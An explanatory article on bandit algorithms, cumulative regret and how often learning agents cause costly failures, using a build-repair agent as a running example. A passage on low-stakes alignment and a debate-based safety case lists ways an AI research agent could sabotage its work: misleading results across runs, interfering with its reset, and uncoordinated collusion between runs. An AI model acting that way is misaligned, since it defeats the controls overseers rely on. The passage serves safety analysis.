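# Cumulative regret and the frequency of costly failures in online learning by AI agents

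## Online learning, regret and costly failures

In online learning, a learner uses the results of its past decisions to improve the next ones, with no separate practice period in which errors are harmless. Recommendation and advertising systems have worked this way for years. An AI agent learns online whenever the outcome of one task changes how it approaches the next.

A learner can often find out how well an action works only by taking it. Most such trials do little harm, but a few may do a great deal. Statisticians and computer scientists have a standard measure of the total loss from learning, called cumulative regret, and they have proved that several simple rules keep it growing slowly. But because regret is a sum, it can look modest even when single losses are very large. Low regret therefore does not by itself establish how often an agent fails, when, or how badly.

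### The bandit problem and regret

For example, a software company might use an agent to repair failing builds (a build is the automatic assembly and testing of a program). For each failure, the agent can edit the faulty code, roll back the latest change, or regenerate the configuration files. A repair scores 1 if the tests then pass and 0 if they do not. The agent sees only the result of the method it used, not what another method would have done on the same build.

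This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace its study to William Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient while still learning which treatment is better. Each available action is an arm. In the standard version, every arm i has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards between 0 and 1, and each play of the arm draws a reward from it, independently of past plays and rewards. The arm's mean reward is μ_i, and the highest mean among the arms is μ*. The gap of arm i, Δ_i = μ* − μ_i, is the average reward the learner gives up each time it plays i instead of the best arm.

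Cumulative regret after T steps adds up those amounts:

R_T = Σ_i Δ_i × E[N_i(T)]

where N_i(T) is the number of times the learner has played arm i and E denotes the average over many runs. Suppose that editing really works 60% of the time, regenerating 50% and rolling back 40%. The gaps are 0, 0.1 and 0.2. If the agent handles 1,000 builds and on average rolls back 100 of them and regenerates 50, its regret is 100 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.1 = 25 repairs.

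Regret measures the quality of the agent's choices, regardless of luck, so a failed repair does not in itself add to it. Editing fails four times in ten but adds no regret, because no other arm would have done better on average.

An agent that picked among the three methods at random would keep losing 0.1 per build, so its regret would grow in proportion to T. The aim is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that regret in this problem must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays, as Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) recount in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. A good learner therefore keeps trying inferior arms, but at longer and longer intervals.

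### Three exploration rules

Suppose the agent has now handled 2,005 builds. It has edited code 1,000 times with 600 successes, rolled back 1,000 times with 400 successes, and regenerated the configuration only five times with two successes. These numbers come from a worked example in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017). Rolling back is almost certainly worse than editing, but five trials provide very little evidence about regenerating.

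A greedy rule plays whichever arm has the best record so far. Here it would edit code from now on and almost certainly never learn whether regenerating is better. It can also get stuck on a bad arm. Russo and colleagues simulated three arms that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the greedy rule did not always end up on the best one. If the 70% arm succeeds on its first two plays, its record beats the starting estimate of 50% for the untried arms. Further plays bring that record towards 70%, which is still above 50%.

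Epsilon-greedy is the simplest fix. With probability 1 − ε the learner plays the arm with the best record so far, and with probability ε it plays an arm drawn at random. The random draws ignore the evidence the learner already has, so it explores rolling back as often as regenerating, even after rolling back has produced a thousand mediocre results. A constant ε also gives linear regret, since the share of random plays never falls. Auer and colleagues proved that regret becomes logarithmic if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the current step number, but this schedule requires a lower bound on the gap between the best and second-best arms, which the learner seldom has. In their simulations of 100,000 plays, the shrinking version nearly always performed best when they tuned it to the problem, but it got worse quickly when they did not.

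Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms replace the random draws with a principle that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner works out how good each arm could plausibly be and plays the one with the best plausible case. In UCB1, the version that Auer and colleagues analysed, the learner plays every arm once and from then on computes an index for each:

index of arm i = observed mean of i + √(2 ln t / n_i)

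where t is the number of plays so far and n_i the number of plays of arm i. It plays the arm with the highest index, records the reward and recomputes. The second term is large for an arm with few trials and shrinks as trials accumulate. It also creeps up with ln t for arms left alone, which is what brings the learner back to them.

The proof of UCB1's regret bound limits how often the algorithm plays each inferior arm. At step t, the probability that an arm's observed mean misses its true mean by more than the bonus, in a given direction, is at most 1/t⁴. Once an inferior arm i has had 8 ln T / Δ_i² plays, its bonus is at most half its gap Δ_i. After that, it can have the highest index only if its observed mean is too high by at least its bonus or the best arm's observed mean is too low by at least its own bonus. The probabilities of these errors, summed over all steps, add up to a small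 constant. The expected number of plays of arm i is therefore at most 8 ln T / Δ_i² + 1 + π²/3. Multiplying this by the gap and summing over the inferior arms gives a regret bound that grows with ln T.

Thompson sampling handles the same uncertainty by random sampling. For each arm, the learner keeps a probability distribution over the arm's true success rate. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the learner starts out treating all success rates as equally likely, this is a beta distribution whose two parameters are the arm's successes plus one and its failures plus one. At each step, the learner draws one success rate per arm from these distributions, plays the arm with the highest draw, and adds the result to that arm's counts. The learner therefore plays each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far.

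For the agent after 2,005 builds the rules give the following.

| Method | Successes / trials | Chance of next play, epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1) | UCB1 index | Chance of next play, Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit code | 600 / 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Roll back | 400 / 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.52 | about 0 |
| Regenerate configuration | 2 / 5 | 0.03 | 2.14 | 0.18 |

With Thompson sampling, the agent regenerates the configuration on the next build with a probability of a little under one in five. With UCB1, it is certain to do so, and if regenerating kept succeeding two times in five, the agent would use it for about 140 builds in a row before the index for regenerating fell below the index for editing. This is sensible when a failed repair wastes a few minutes. But all three rules work from averages and counts, and none has a term for how bad an arm's worst result might be.

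### Mistakes, costly failures and catastrophes

A reward of 0 or 1 does not show how much an outcome harms the company. If the tests still fail after a repair, the agent has made an ordinary mistake and tries again. A costly failure is a single outcome whose loss is large compared with an ordinary step's reward, but from which the company recovers. For example, a regenerated configuration might pass every test and then take the company's web shop offline for a day. A catastrophe is a failure that no later good performance can make up for, such as overwriting the only copy of the customer database.

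Bandit theory can represent the outage as a very low reward, but it has no natural way to represent the lost database. In the standard model, each reward is a fresh draw from the same distribution, so the learner faces the same problem tomorrow whatever it did today. The proofs rely on this assumption. Handling irreversible harm requires different methods, such as asking for help before acting.

Even when all failures are recoverable, two agents with the same total loss can differ in how often they have costly failures. If one agent loses 0.01 on each of 10,000 builds, and another handles 9,999 builds perfectly but loses 100 on the remaining one, both lose 100 in total. The first has no costly failures, while the second has a failure rate (the share of steps on which a costly failure occurs) of one in 10,000. A company that counts working hours may be indifferent between the two, but one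 that has to explain an outage to its customers will prefer the first.

Zero regret also doesn't imply a zero failure rate. If editing code has the best average outcome even though one edit in a thousand causes an outage, an agent that edits every time has zero regret and keeps causing outages at that rate.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether a low average loss is good enough depends on how much harm a single decision can do. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, only average behaviour matters, measured over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Among other things, this requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

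In such a setting, he argues, developers do not have to foresee every difficult case. When the inputs change (the company adopts a new programming language, say), the system may do badly for a while, but it adapts as training continues on the new cases. Since each decision matters little, the whole period of adaptation does little harm. Developers still have to find a good objective to train on.

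His formal version resembles a regret bound. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and acts as intended at every later step. Let ρ be the most that the choice of one output can change U_t, and let k be the number of steps before the system has trained on what it has just seen. The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system, one that acts as intended throughout, would achieve.

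The argument measures the loss from each decision. Let U_t(y) be the utility that results from output y at step t, assuming intended behaviour from then on. If y*_t is the intended output and y_t the actual one, the loss at step t is U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t). Because U_t(y_t) equals U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}), the one-step losses add up exactly to the total shortfall, and online learning theory bounds sums of this kind. For convex losses, where every downhill path leads to the best solution, ordinary gradient-based training has a bound of the required form. Christiano acknowledges that he has no proof for neural networks, whose losses are not convex, but he is optimistic on the heuristic grounds that where training fails to find the best model, it also handicaps the aligned model used for comparison. He also acknowledges that nobody can compute U_t exactly, because some consequences appear only years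 later.

If ρ is 1, k is 100 and the constant is ignored, the bound allows a total shortfall of 100,000 after a million decisions, or an average of 0.1 per decision. After a hundred million decisions, the allowed average falls to 0.01. But if one decision can destroy all the value of the system's work, ρ is as large as that total value, and the system could lose all of it on the first day without violating the bound. Christiano therefore splits the alignment problem into low stakes and "handling catastrophes", and says that he does not quite know how to formulate the second part.

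Whether anyone can establish that ρ is small is a harder question. Christiano points out that a situation can be unsafe even when the individual stakes are small. Even if safeguards meant that any large change took thousands of small steps, things could still deteriorate gradually if people did not understand those steps. Continued training would not help, because it corrects only what the people or systems that assign rewards can recognise as bad.

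The research note *low vs high stakes alignment* considers a disaster that happens once 100 preconditions hold, each harmless in itself. One could call this setting low-stakes by counting each precondition as a harm, or high-stakes because the preconditions together lead to disaster. The note does not settle which is correct. The first option seems workable only if someone can recognise a precondition when it occurs.

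In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe in a given use) for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. In training, a simulated human judge decides debates between AI systems, and the results determine the agent's reward. To keep the stakes low, the agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours per question, and sends back a paper. Its operators then reset the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues argue that sabotage would take at least Z bad actions, and that an agent with a low enough error rate is very unlikely to take that many in one run, even if every error does as much harm as it could.

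Buhl and colleagues list several ways the count could fail. Continued training may make the agent more capable, so that fewer bad actions suffice. Subtly misleading results may build up over many runs. The agent may interfere with the reset. Separate runs may also coordinate without communicating, because the same underlying system produces them all.

Buhl and colleagues also add a term to the regret bound, making it O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the share of cases that the system still gets wrong when training has gone as planned. The added term grows in proportion to T, so the bound no longer guarantees sublinear regret, and limiting total regret depends on keeping ρ small. If ε′ is one in a thousand, the bound allows about a thousand errors in a million decisions and a hundred thousand in a hundred million. Buhl and colleagues write that the low-stakes claim probably will not hold for the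 most dangerous superhuman systems, but they think it plausible for early systems that developers keep under careful conditions.

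## How many costly failures a regret bound allows

UCB algorithms limit how often the learner plays an arm that is bad on average. The number of costly failures that can still occur depends on whether the best arm can fail, how much harm a failure does, and whether the reward accounts for that harm.

### How often UCB1 plays a bad arm

Auer and colleagues show that, in T steps, UCB1 plays an inferior arm with gap Δ at most 8 ln T / Δ² times on average, plus about four. Over a million steps, ln T is 13.8, so an arm with a gap of 0.1 gets at most about 11,050 plays on average. Each play adds an average of 0.1 to regret, for a total of at most about 1,105. An arm with a gap of 0.5 gets at most about 442 plays, which add at most about 221 to regret.

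The worse an arm is on average, the less often UCB1 tries it. The limit on plays also rises slowly with time. A second million steps adds only about 550 plays to the limit for the arm with a gap of 0.1.

In practice UCB1 usually plays bad arms even less than this. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, derived a nearly exact play count by comparing the algorithm with an idealised version that has no noise. In the idealised version, the indices of all arms stay equal, because the learner always plays whichever arm has the highest index and so pulls it back down. With two arms, if the better one gets n plays, the other gets

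n / (1 + Δ√n / γ)²

plays, where γ = √(2 ln T) and the two counts add up to T. In simulations of 3,000 steps, the average regret closely matched this theory. The next table compares the two approaches over a million steps. Its last two columns come from solving the equation for two arms whose rewards have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Gap | Upper limit on plays | Upper limit on regret | Nearly exact plays | Nearly exact regret |
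|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 442 | 221 | 108 | 54 |
| 0.1 | 11,050 | 1,105 | 2,500 | 250 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 (no real limit) | 10,000 | 114,000 | 1,140 |

The last row matters most for costly failures because a rare failure may lower an arm's average only slightly. UCB1 plays the arm in that row, which has a gap of 0.01, more than a hundred thousand times. If that arm fails once in 10,000 plays, the learner can expect about 11 failures from it.

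Epsilon-greedy with a constant ε has no comparable limit. With ε = 0.1 and two arms, the learner picks the inferior arm at random on one step in twenty, or 50,000 times in a million steps and 500,000 times in ten million. If that arm fails once in 1,000 plays, these random picks cause about 50 failures in a million steps and 500 in ten million. If the arm's gap is 0.5, UCB1 plays it at most about 442 times in a million steps and 516 times in ten million, so the expected number of failures is at most about half a failure in either case.

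Letting ε shrink solves this problem and also limits the chance of a bad play at a given step. Auer and colleagues analysed a version in which ε at step t is the smaller of 1 and cK/(d²t), where K is the number of arms, d is the lower bound on the gaps that this schedule needs and c is a constant above 5. Once ε is below 1, the chance of playing a given inferior arm at step t is at most about c/(d²t). With two arms, d = 0.1 and c = 6, the learner plays at random for the first 1,200 steps, but by step one million this limit has fallen to about 0.0006. Auer and colleagues point out that this is stronger than their result for UCB1, which limits only the total number of bad plays.

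### From regret to failures

To connect regret with failures, one has to put the failures into the reward. Suppose that arm a brings an average benefit of v_a per step and fails with probability p_a, and that each failure costs C. Its mean reward is then

μ_a = v_a − C × p_a

What follows is a short derivation from the definition of regret and does not come from a published source. Let F be the expected number of failures in T steps and V the expected total benefit, so that the learner's expected total reward is V − C × F. Write v* and p* for the benefit and failure probability of the best arm. Playing that arm throughout would bring T × v* − C × T × p*. Regret is the difference between the two totals:

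R_T = (T × v* − C × T × p*) − (V − C × F)

Solving for the failures gives

F − T × p* = (R_T + V − T × v*) / C

The left side is the number of failures beyond those that the best arm would have caused. On the right, V − T × v* is the extra benefit the learner gained by playing arms with a higher benefit than the best arm, and it is negative if the learner gained less than the best arm would have given. The excess failures equal the sum of regret and extra benefit, divided by the cost of a failure.

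A small regret therefore does not always mean few excess failures, because a large extra benefit can offset them. Regret also leaves out the best arm's own failures, T × p*.

### When the best arm is the one that fails

Suppose the software company's repair agent has two new methods. Method A brings a benefit of 0.5 per build and never causes an outage. Method B brings 0.6, but one build in 10,000 takes the web shop offline, which reduces the reward by 500. B's mean reward is 0.6 − 500/10,000 = 0.55, so B is the best arm.

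An agent that uses B for a million builds has zero regret and causes about 100 outages. These cost 50,000 in total, but B's additional benefit over A is 100,000, so an agent that always uses A has a regret of 50,000 even though it causes no outages. If 500 covers all the harm of an outage, the company should prefer the first agent.

Maintenance planning has the same structure. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) considers an operator who replaces parts at fixed intervals without knowing how long they last, and must learn the best interval while the equipment runs. Regret is the expected total cost minus what the best interval would have cost over the same period. Some parts can break before their scheduled replacement even under the best interval, and the cost of those breakdowns does not count as regret.

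The number of outages that a regret bound allows in the repair example also depends heavily on C, the cost of an outage. B stops being the best arm when C rises above 1,000, since 0.6 − 1,000/10,000 = 0.5. An agent with zero regret therefore causes about 100 outages in a million builds when C is 990 and none when C is 1,010.

Near this threshold, the agent can make the wrong choice every time and still have low regret. At a cost of 1,010, B's mean is 0.499, only 0.001 per build below A's. An agent that always uses B has a regret of 1,000 over a million builds, which is less than the 1,105 that the UCB1 bound allows for an arm with a gap of 0.1. It also causes about 100 outages that the best arm would have avoided. The formula also gives 100, which is the regret of 1,000 plus the extra benefit of 100,000, divided by 1,010. Almost all of these failures come from the benefit term.

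If one arm never fails, sublinear regret limits the long-run failure rate. The learner's average reward must eventually be at least as high as that arm's, so the average cost of failures cannot exceed the extra benefit the learner gains over the safe arm. If v_0 is the benefit of the safe arm and v_max the highest benefit of any arm, the long-run failure rate is at most (v_max − v_0)/C. In the example with a cost of 500, this is 0.1/500, or 200 outages per million builds. B's actual rate is half that. The limit falls as C rises, so a company that enters a high cost for outages gets a learner that causes fewer of them, provided the learner runs long enough for its average regret to become negligible.

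### Higher costs and weaker guarantees

That proviso becomes harder to meet as failures become more severe. The UCB1 bound assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but the rewards in the example range from −499.4 to 0.6. The usual remedy is to divide all rewards by the length of this range, run the algorithm, and multiply the resulting regret by the same number. *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* (Hadiji and Stoltz, 2020) states regret bounds with the length of the range as a factor.

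At a cost of 500, dividing by 500 shrinks the gap between methods A and B from 0.05 to 0.0001. For a million steps, the UCB1 bound on plays of the inferior arm is then about 11 billion, and the bound exceeds the number of steps until the agent has handled roughly 19 billion builds.

In this example, UCB1 would split the million builds almost evenly, with about 507,000 for B and 493,000 for A. This is because the exploration bonus is still about 3.7 in the original units after half a million uses of each method, more than seventy times the gap. The regret would be about 25,000, with about 51 outages. That is half as many outages as under the zero-regret rule, but only because the agent hasn't yet learned to prefer B.

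A worst-case bound holds for any gap Δ. The regret from one inferior arm cannot exceed 8 ln T / Δ, apart from a small constant, or T × Δ, because the learner has only T steps. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use this reasoning to show that UCB's regret is at most of order √(KT ln T). For two arms and a million steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the two limits are equal when the gap is about 0.0105, and each is then about 10,500. If a failure causes a loss of C, and C is large compared with the benefits, the worst-case regret is about 10,500 × C.

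Dividing by C to count failures, as in the formula above, cancels the cost. Apart from the benefit term, the worst-case bound allows about 10,500 excess failures in a million steps, whether each one costs 50 or 5,000. A higher cost increases the total loss the bound permits, but it reduces the number of failures the bound allows only by shrinking the benefit term, which is at most T/C if benefits lie between 0 and 1.

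Better proofs and algorithms can remove only part of this. Han and colleagues proved that UCB1's worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to √(KT ln T), so a sharper proof could not bring it down to √(KT), the lowest rate any algorithm can achieve. Other algorithms do reach √(KT), as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report, but their worst-case regret still scales with the range of the rewards.

An agent with two methods may cause far fewer failures than the limit of 10,500, because a worst-case bound has to cover arms that fail on half of all steps as well as arms that fail once in 10,000. If neither method fails more often than B does, even choosing the worse method at every step causes only about 100 failures in a million steps, so the limit is correct but too high to be useful.

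Algorithms that use the variance of the rewards can do much better with rare failures. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe UCB-V, which bases its exploration bonus on the variance as well as the range. *Agent Alpha* (2026), which applies tree search to AI agents that operate computers, has a bound of this kind, which limits the expected plays of an inferior arm to

8σ² ln T / Δ² + 16 ln T / (3Δ) + 2

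where σ² is a measure of how much the arm's results vary. B's rewards have a variance of about 25, or 0.0001 after division by 500². For an inferior arm with that variance and a rescaled gap of 0.0001, the formula gives about 1.8 million plays in a million steps, compared with 11 billion from the UCB1 bound. This is still no real limit after a million steps, but it becomes one after about two million instead of 19 billion.

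All of these calculations assume that the operator knows C in advance. Hadiji and Stoltz studied the case where rewards are bounded but the bounds are unknown. When the range is known, UCB algorithms have regret of order ln T on any fixed problem and of order √(T ln T) in the worst case. When it is unknown, no algorithm can achieve both rates, and an algorithm whose worst-case regret grows like √T must have regret of at least order √T on fixed problems too.

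The proof changes one inferior arm so that it very occasionally gives an enormous reward, which makes it the best arm. A learner that has rarely played this arm can't tell whether the enormous reward exists, so it has to keep trying the arm.

Not knowing how costly a failure could be is less of an obstacle than not knowing the highest possible reward, which Hadiji and Stoltz identify as the main difficulty. They cite work by Honda and Takemura from 2015 that achieves regret of order ln T with no lower limit on rewards, and so no limit on the cost of a failure, as long as the learner knows the upper limit. A company that knows the most a good repair can bring, but not how expensive an outage could be, can therefore still get logarithmic regret in the long run. The constant in front of the logarithm will depend on how the rewards are distributed, including the losses from outages.

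### When the reward leaves out the cost

So far every outage has lowered the agent's reward. But the company might reward the agent only for the benefit of each repair and record outages in a separate system. The agent then receives a reward of 0.6 for method B and 0.5 for method A, so A looks like an inferior arm with a gap of 0.1.

The UCB1 bound now harms the company because it limits the use of A, the safe method, to about 11,050 builds in a million on average. The agent must use B for at least 989,000 builds on average, which causes about 99 outages. If each outage really costs 2,000, the outages cost the company about 198,000, twice the additional benefit of about 99,000 from B. A better learning algorithm would find B sooner and cause slightly more outages. The company's real loss compared with using A throughout grows in proportion to the number of builds, even though the regret that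 the agent measures grows logarithmically.

Two learners with similar regret guarantees may cause such unrecorded harm at different rates. *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (Dai, Flanigan and colleagues, 2024) studied recommendation systems that only sometimes see a user's reaction to an item. Each item is an arm, and the system's objective fully matches how much the user likes the items. But some harms, such as polarisation, arise from how often people see a type of content and do not show up in how much one person likes one item.

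Dai and colleagues built several algorithms with sublinear regret and worked out how the number of times each plays an arm changes when users start reacting to that arm more often. One algorithm, which eliminates arms once they look inferior, plays the arm less, while a variant of it plays inferior arms more. Their regret bounds are of order ln T and (ln T)² respectively, so both have a low average loss, but they can expose users to quite different amounts of content such as inflammatory posts. Dai and colleagues conclude that designers should look at how often an algorithm chooses each type of content as well as at its regret.

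One response is to measure safety separately. In constrained reinforcement learning, the learner must keep a cost below a set limit while maximising its reward. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) reports separate totals for regret and violations of the cost limit in its experiments, which reveals harm that a single regret figure would hide. However, the violation total adds up the differences between the average cost and the limit over all rounds of training before setting a negative result to zero, so rounds with costs below the limit can cancel out rounds above it.

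Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, show why such cancelling is a problem. Suppose one arm has a reward of 0.5 and no risk, while another has a reward of 1 and always does harm. If harm may occur on at most a share α of all steps, the best plan is to play the harmful arm on exactly that share. With α = 0.1, that is 100,000 harmful steps in a million, and any learner with low regret must come close to that. They give the example of clinical trials, where alternating between a useless placebo and a harmful dose would not be good for any patient.

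Chen and colleagues therefore calculate the loss separately for each step. The loss is the shortfall in reward or the amount by which the arm's average risk exceeds α, whichever is larger, so a high reward can't make up for excessive risk. Their algorithm keeps optimistic estimates of each arm's reward and risk. It discards every arm whose optimistic risk estimate is above α, then plays the remaining arm with the highest optimistic reward estimate. They prove that the number of plays of unsafe arms then grows only logarithmically.

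The rule still permits failures by arms whose average risk is below α. It can also take a long time to discard an arm that fails rarely, because it treats each arm as safe until the evidence shows otherwise. Suppose the company records outages as the risk and sets α at one outage in 20,000 builds, half the rate of method B. Over a million builds, the leading term of the bound by Chen and colleagues allows about 715,000 uses of B, which would cause about 72 outages.

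## Why rare failures are learned by suffering them

Suppose the company's agent has used a new repair method on 1,000 builds without an outage. If the method causes an outage on one build in 1,000 on average, there was still about a 37% chance of seeing none. A method that never causes outages would produce the same record, so the company cannot confidently tell the two apart after 1,000 clean builds.

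If an arm fails with probability p, the chance of no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This stays close to 1 until n is a sizeable fraction of 1/p. For example, at a failure rate of one in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance of seeing no failures in 100 trials. The agent needs about 1/p real trials to learn anything useful about a failure rate of p, unless the company has another source of information, such as a simulator designed to produce failures.

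### The rule of three

To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, the agent needs n trials without a failure, where n is large enough that a rate of p would produce that result at most 5% of the time, or (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, n must be about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ruling out a rate of one failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such trials, and ruling out one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

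The rule is a special case of an exact confidence bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (Garivier and Cappé, 2011) uses this bound in one of its bandit algorithms. The bound also covers records that include failures. If the agent has seen one failure, it needs about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to rule out a rate of one in 1,000.

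A method that is safer than the limit can easily miss this standard. If its true failure rate is one in 2,000, it has a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. A method with a true rate of one in 1,000 causes three outages on average in those 3,000 trials.

### The Lai-Robbins bound

A bandit learner needs more evidence than this, because even a 5% chance of settling on the wrong arm would give regret that grows in proportion to the number of steps. Lai and Robbins worked out how much more. Their result uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for two failure rates p and q is

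kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the average evidence that one trial of an arm with failure rate p provides against the hypothesis that its rate is q. It is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart.

Suppose that the arms differ only in their failure rates, that the best arm fails at rate q and that a worse arm fails at rate p. For large T, the expected number of plays of the worse arm is then at least about

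ln T / kl(p, q)

The bound applies to any learner that performs reasonably on every problem of this kind. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2023) defines this to mean that the number of times the learner plays each inferior arm grows more slowly than any power of T, such as T^0.1. This condition excludes a rule that always plays the same arm, which has no regret when that arm is the best and very high regret otherwise.

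Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's proof compares the real problem with an altered one in which the worse arm fails slightly less often than the best arm. In the altered problem, a good learner must play that arm almost all the time. After n plays of the arm, the typical record of results is about e^(n × kl(p, q)) times more likely in the real problem than in the altered one. If the learner stops playing the arm after 90% of the plays that the bound requires, this factor is T^0.9, so the learner also stops that early in the altered problem with a probability of at least about 1/T^0.9. When it does, it misses the best arm on nearly all T steps. Averaged over all runs, that is about T^0.1 misses, which the condition on the learner does not allow.

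### Failures at different degrees of rarity

Suppose two repair methods bring the same benefit, but one causes outages on 2% of builds and the other on 1%. The divergence is about 0.0039. Over a million builds, the bound gives about 3,530 uses of the worse method, which cause about 71 outages.

If the rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, each trial provides only about a tenth as much evidence, so the number of uses rises to about 35,700. Each use is also a tenth as likely to cause an outage, so the total number of outages is again about 71. When one rate is twice the other, making failures rarer spreads them over more builds but does not reduce the number that the agent has to cause to learn which method is safer.

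The ratio between the rates matters much more. If both rates are small and the worse arm fails r times as often as the best, the bound on failures from the worse arm is approximately r ln T / (r ln r − r + 1). The next table gives the results for a million steps. In its last column, the failures that the best arm would have caused on the same steps are subtracted.

| Worse rate divided by best rate | Failures from the worse arm | Failures beyond those of the best arm |
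|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3,140 | 285 |
| 1.5 | 192 | 64 |
| 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 |

These figures are asymptotic estimates, accurate only as T grows without limit, and they clearly stop holding when the required plays approach the number of steps available. With a ratio of 2, the estimate reaches half a million plays when the worse arm fails about once in 7,000 steps. At much lower rates, a learner cannot reliably tell the arms apart within a million steps. If the worse arm fails once in 100,000 steps, for example, even playing it at every step causes only about ten failures.

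The estimate can also be too high for moderate values of T. Garivier and Cappé ran 50,000 simulations of up to 20,000 steps each, with two arms that succeed 90% and 80% of the time. Their KL-UCB algorithm played the worse arm clearly less often than the formula predicts, and they call the formula "quite pessimistic" at these run lengths.

### When one failure is enough

If the best arm never fails, a single failure proves that an arm is not the best one. Because kl(p, 0) is infinite for any p above zero, the Lai-Robbins bound no longer requires the number of plays to grow with ln T.

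For example, suppose the company knows that one of five repair methods never causes an outage, but doesn't know which one. It also knows that all five are otherwise equally good. The agent can use one method until it causes an outage, then drop it permanently and move on to another. The agent will cause at most four outages this way, however long it runs. If the company also knows which method is safe, the agent doesn't need to try the others.

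But this reasoning fails if a risky method might have other advantages. In the earlier example, method B brings 0.1 more per build than the safe method A, and an outage loses 500, so B is worth using if it causes fewer than one outage in 5,000 builds. One outage doesn't show whether B's rate is above or below that limit, so the agent has to estimate the rate, which may take several outages.

### What plain UCB costs

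When failures are rare, UCB1's regret is far above the Lai-Robbins lower bound because its exploration bonus doesn't depend on how much the rewards vary. The rewards of an arm that succeeds 99.8% of the time vary little, so its average is quite precise after a few thousand plays. UCB1 still gives it the same bonus as an arm that has been played equally often and fails half the time.

If an arm fails at rate p and the best arm fails at half that rate, the gap Δ is p/2. The UCB1 limit of 8 ln T / Δ² plays is then 32 ln T / p², which allows 32 ln T / p failures. Under UCB1, an arm that fails less often can therefore cause more failures in total, if the run is long enough. Over a billion steps, the limit allows about 33,000 failures from an arm that fails 2% of the time and about 332,000 from one that fails 0.2% of the time. The Lai-Robbins estimate is just over 100 failures in both cases.

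For the variance-based UCB-V, Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2007), in *Tuning Bandit Algorithms in Stochastic Environments*, analysed the following index, written here for rewards between 0 and 1:

index = observed mean + √(2 V E / n) + 3E / n

where V is the variance of the arm's rewards so far, n is its number of plays and E is a multiple of ln t, such as 1.2 ln t. The last term protects against a misleading variance estimate. An arm that has never failed, for instance, has an observed variance of zero, even if it does sometimes fail.

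With this choice of E and two arms, their regret bound limits the expected plays of the inferior arm to 10 (σ²/Δ² + 2/Δ) ln T, where σ² is that arm's true variance. For an arm that fails at a low rate p, the variance is close to p. If the gap is p/2, each term in the brackets is about 4/p, so the bound grows as ln T / p instead of ln T / p². Over a million steps, the bound allows about 1,100 failures from that arm, whether the two arms' failure rates are 2% and 1% or 0.2% and 0.1%.

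KL-UCB uses the divergence directly. For each arm, Garivier and Cappé compute the highest success rate q that satisfies

n × kl(observed success rate, q) ≤ ln t

and the learner plays the arm with the highest q. (Their proof adds a small term to the right-hand side, which they recommend leaving out in practice.) For rewards of 0 or 1, they prove that the number of plays of an inferior arm matches the Lai-Robbins bound as T grows.

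The next table shows the effect of these differences over a million steps. The UCB1 and UCB-V rows ignore noise and give the split at which both arms have the same index, following the approach of Han and colleagues. The KL-UCB row gives the Lai-Robbins value.

| Algorithm | Plays of the worse arm, 2% against 1% | Failures from it | Plays of the worse arm, 0.2% against 0.1% | Failures from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
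| UCB1 | 114,000 | 2,280 | 433,000 | 870 |
| UCB-V | 13,500 | 270 | 107,000 | 215 |
| KL-UCB | 3,530 | 71 | 35,700 | 71 |

UCB1 causes fewer failures at the lower rates only because a million steps are too few for it to learn much. It still uses the worse arm on 43% of those steps.

If one arm never fails and the arms differ only in their failures, KL-UCB incurs at most one failure from each unsafe arm. An arm that has never failed has an index of exactly 1, and one failure permanently lowers its index below 1, so KL-UCB never plays it again. This requires no advance knowledge that a safe arm exists. By contrast, UCB1 incurs about 430 failures in a million steps when one arm never fails and another fails once in 1,000 plays.

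In the simulations by Garivier and Cappé, UCB-V did worse than its theory might suggest. They attribute this to the last term of its index, which does not shrink to zero for an inferior arm because the number of plays of such an arm grows no faster than ln t. KL-UCB improved most on plain UCB when average rewards were very low, with a best arm that succeeded 10% of the time and others that succeeded 5%, 2% or 1%. Swapping successes and failures leaves the divergence unchanged, so rare successes are mathematically similar to rare failures.

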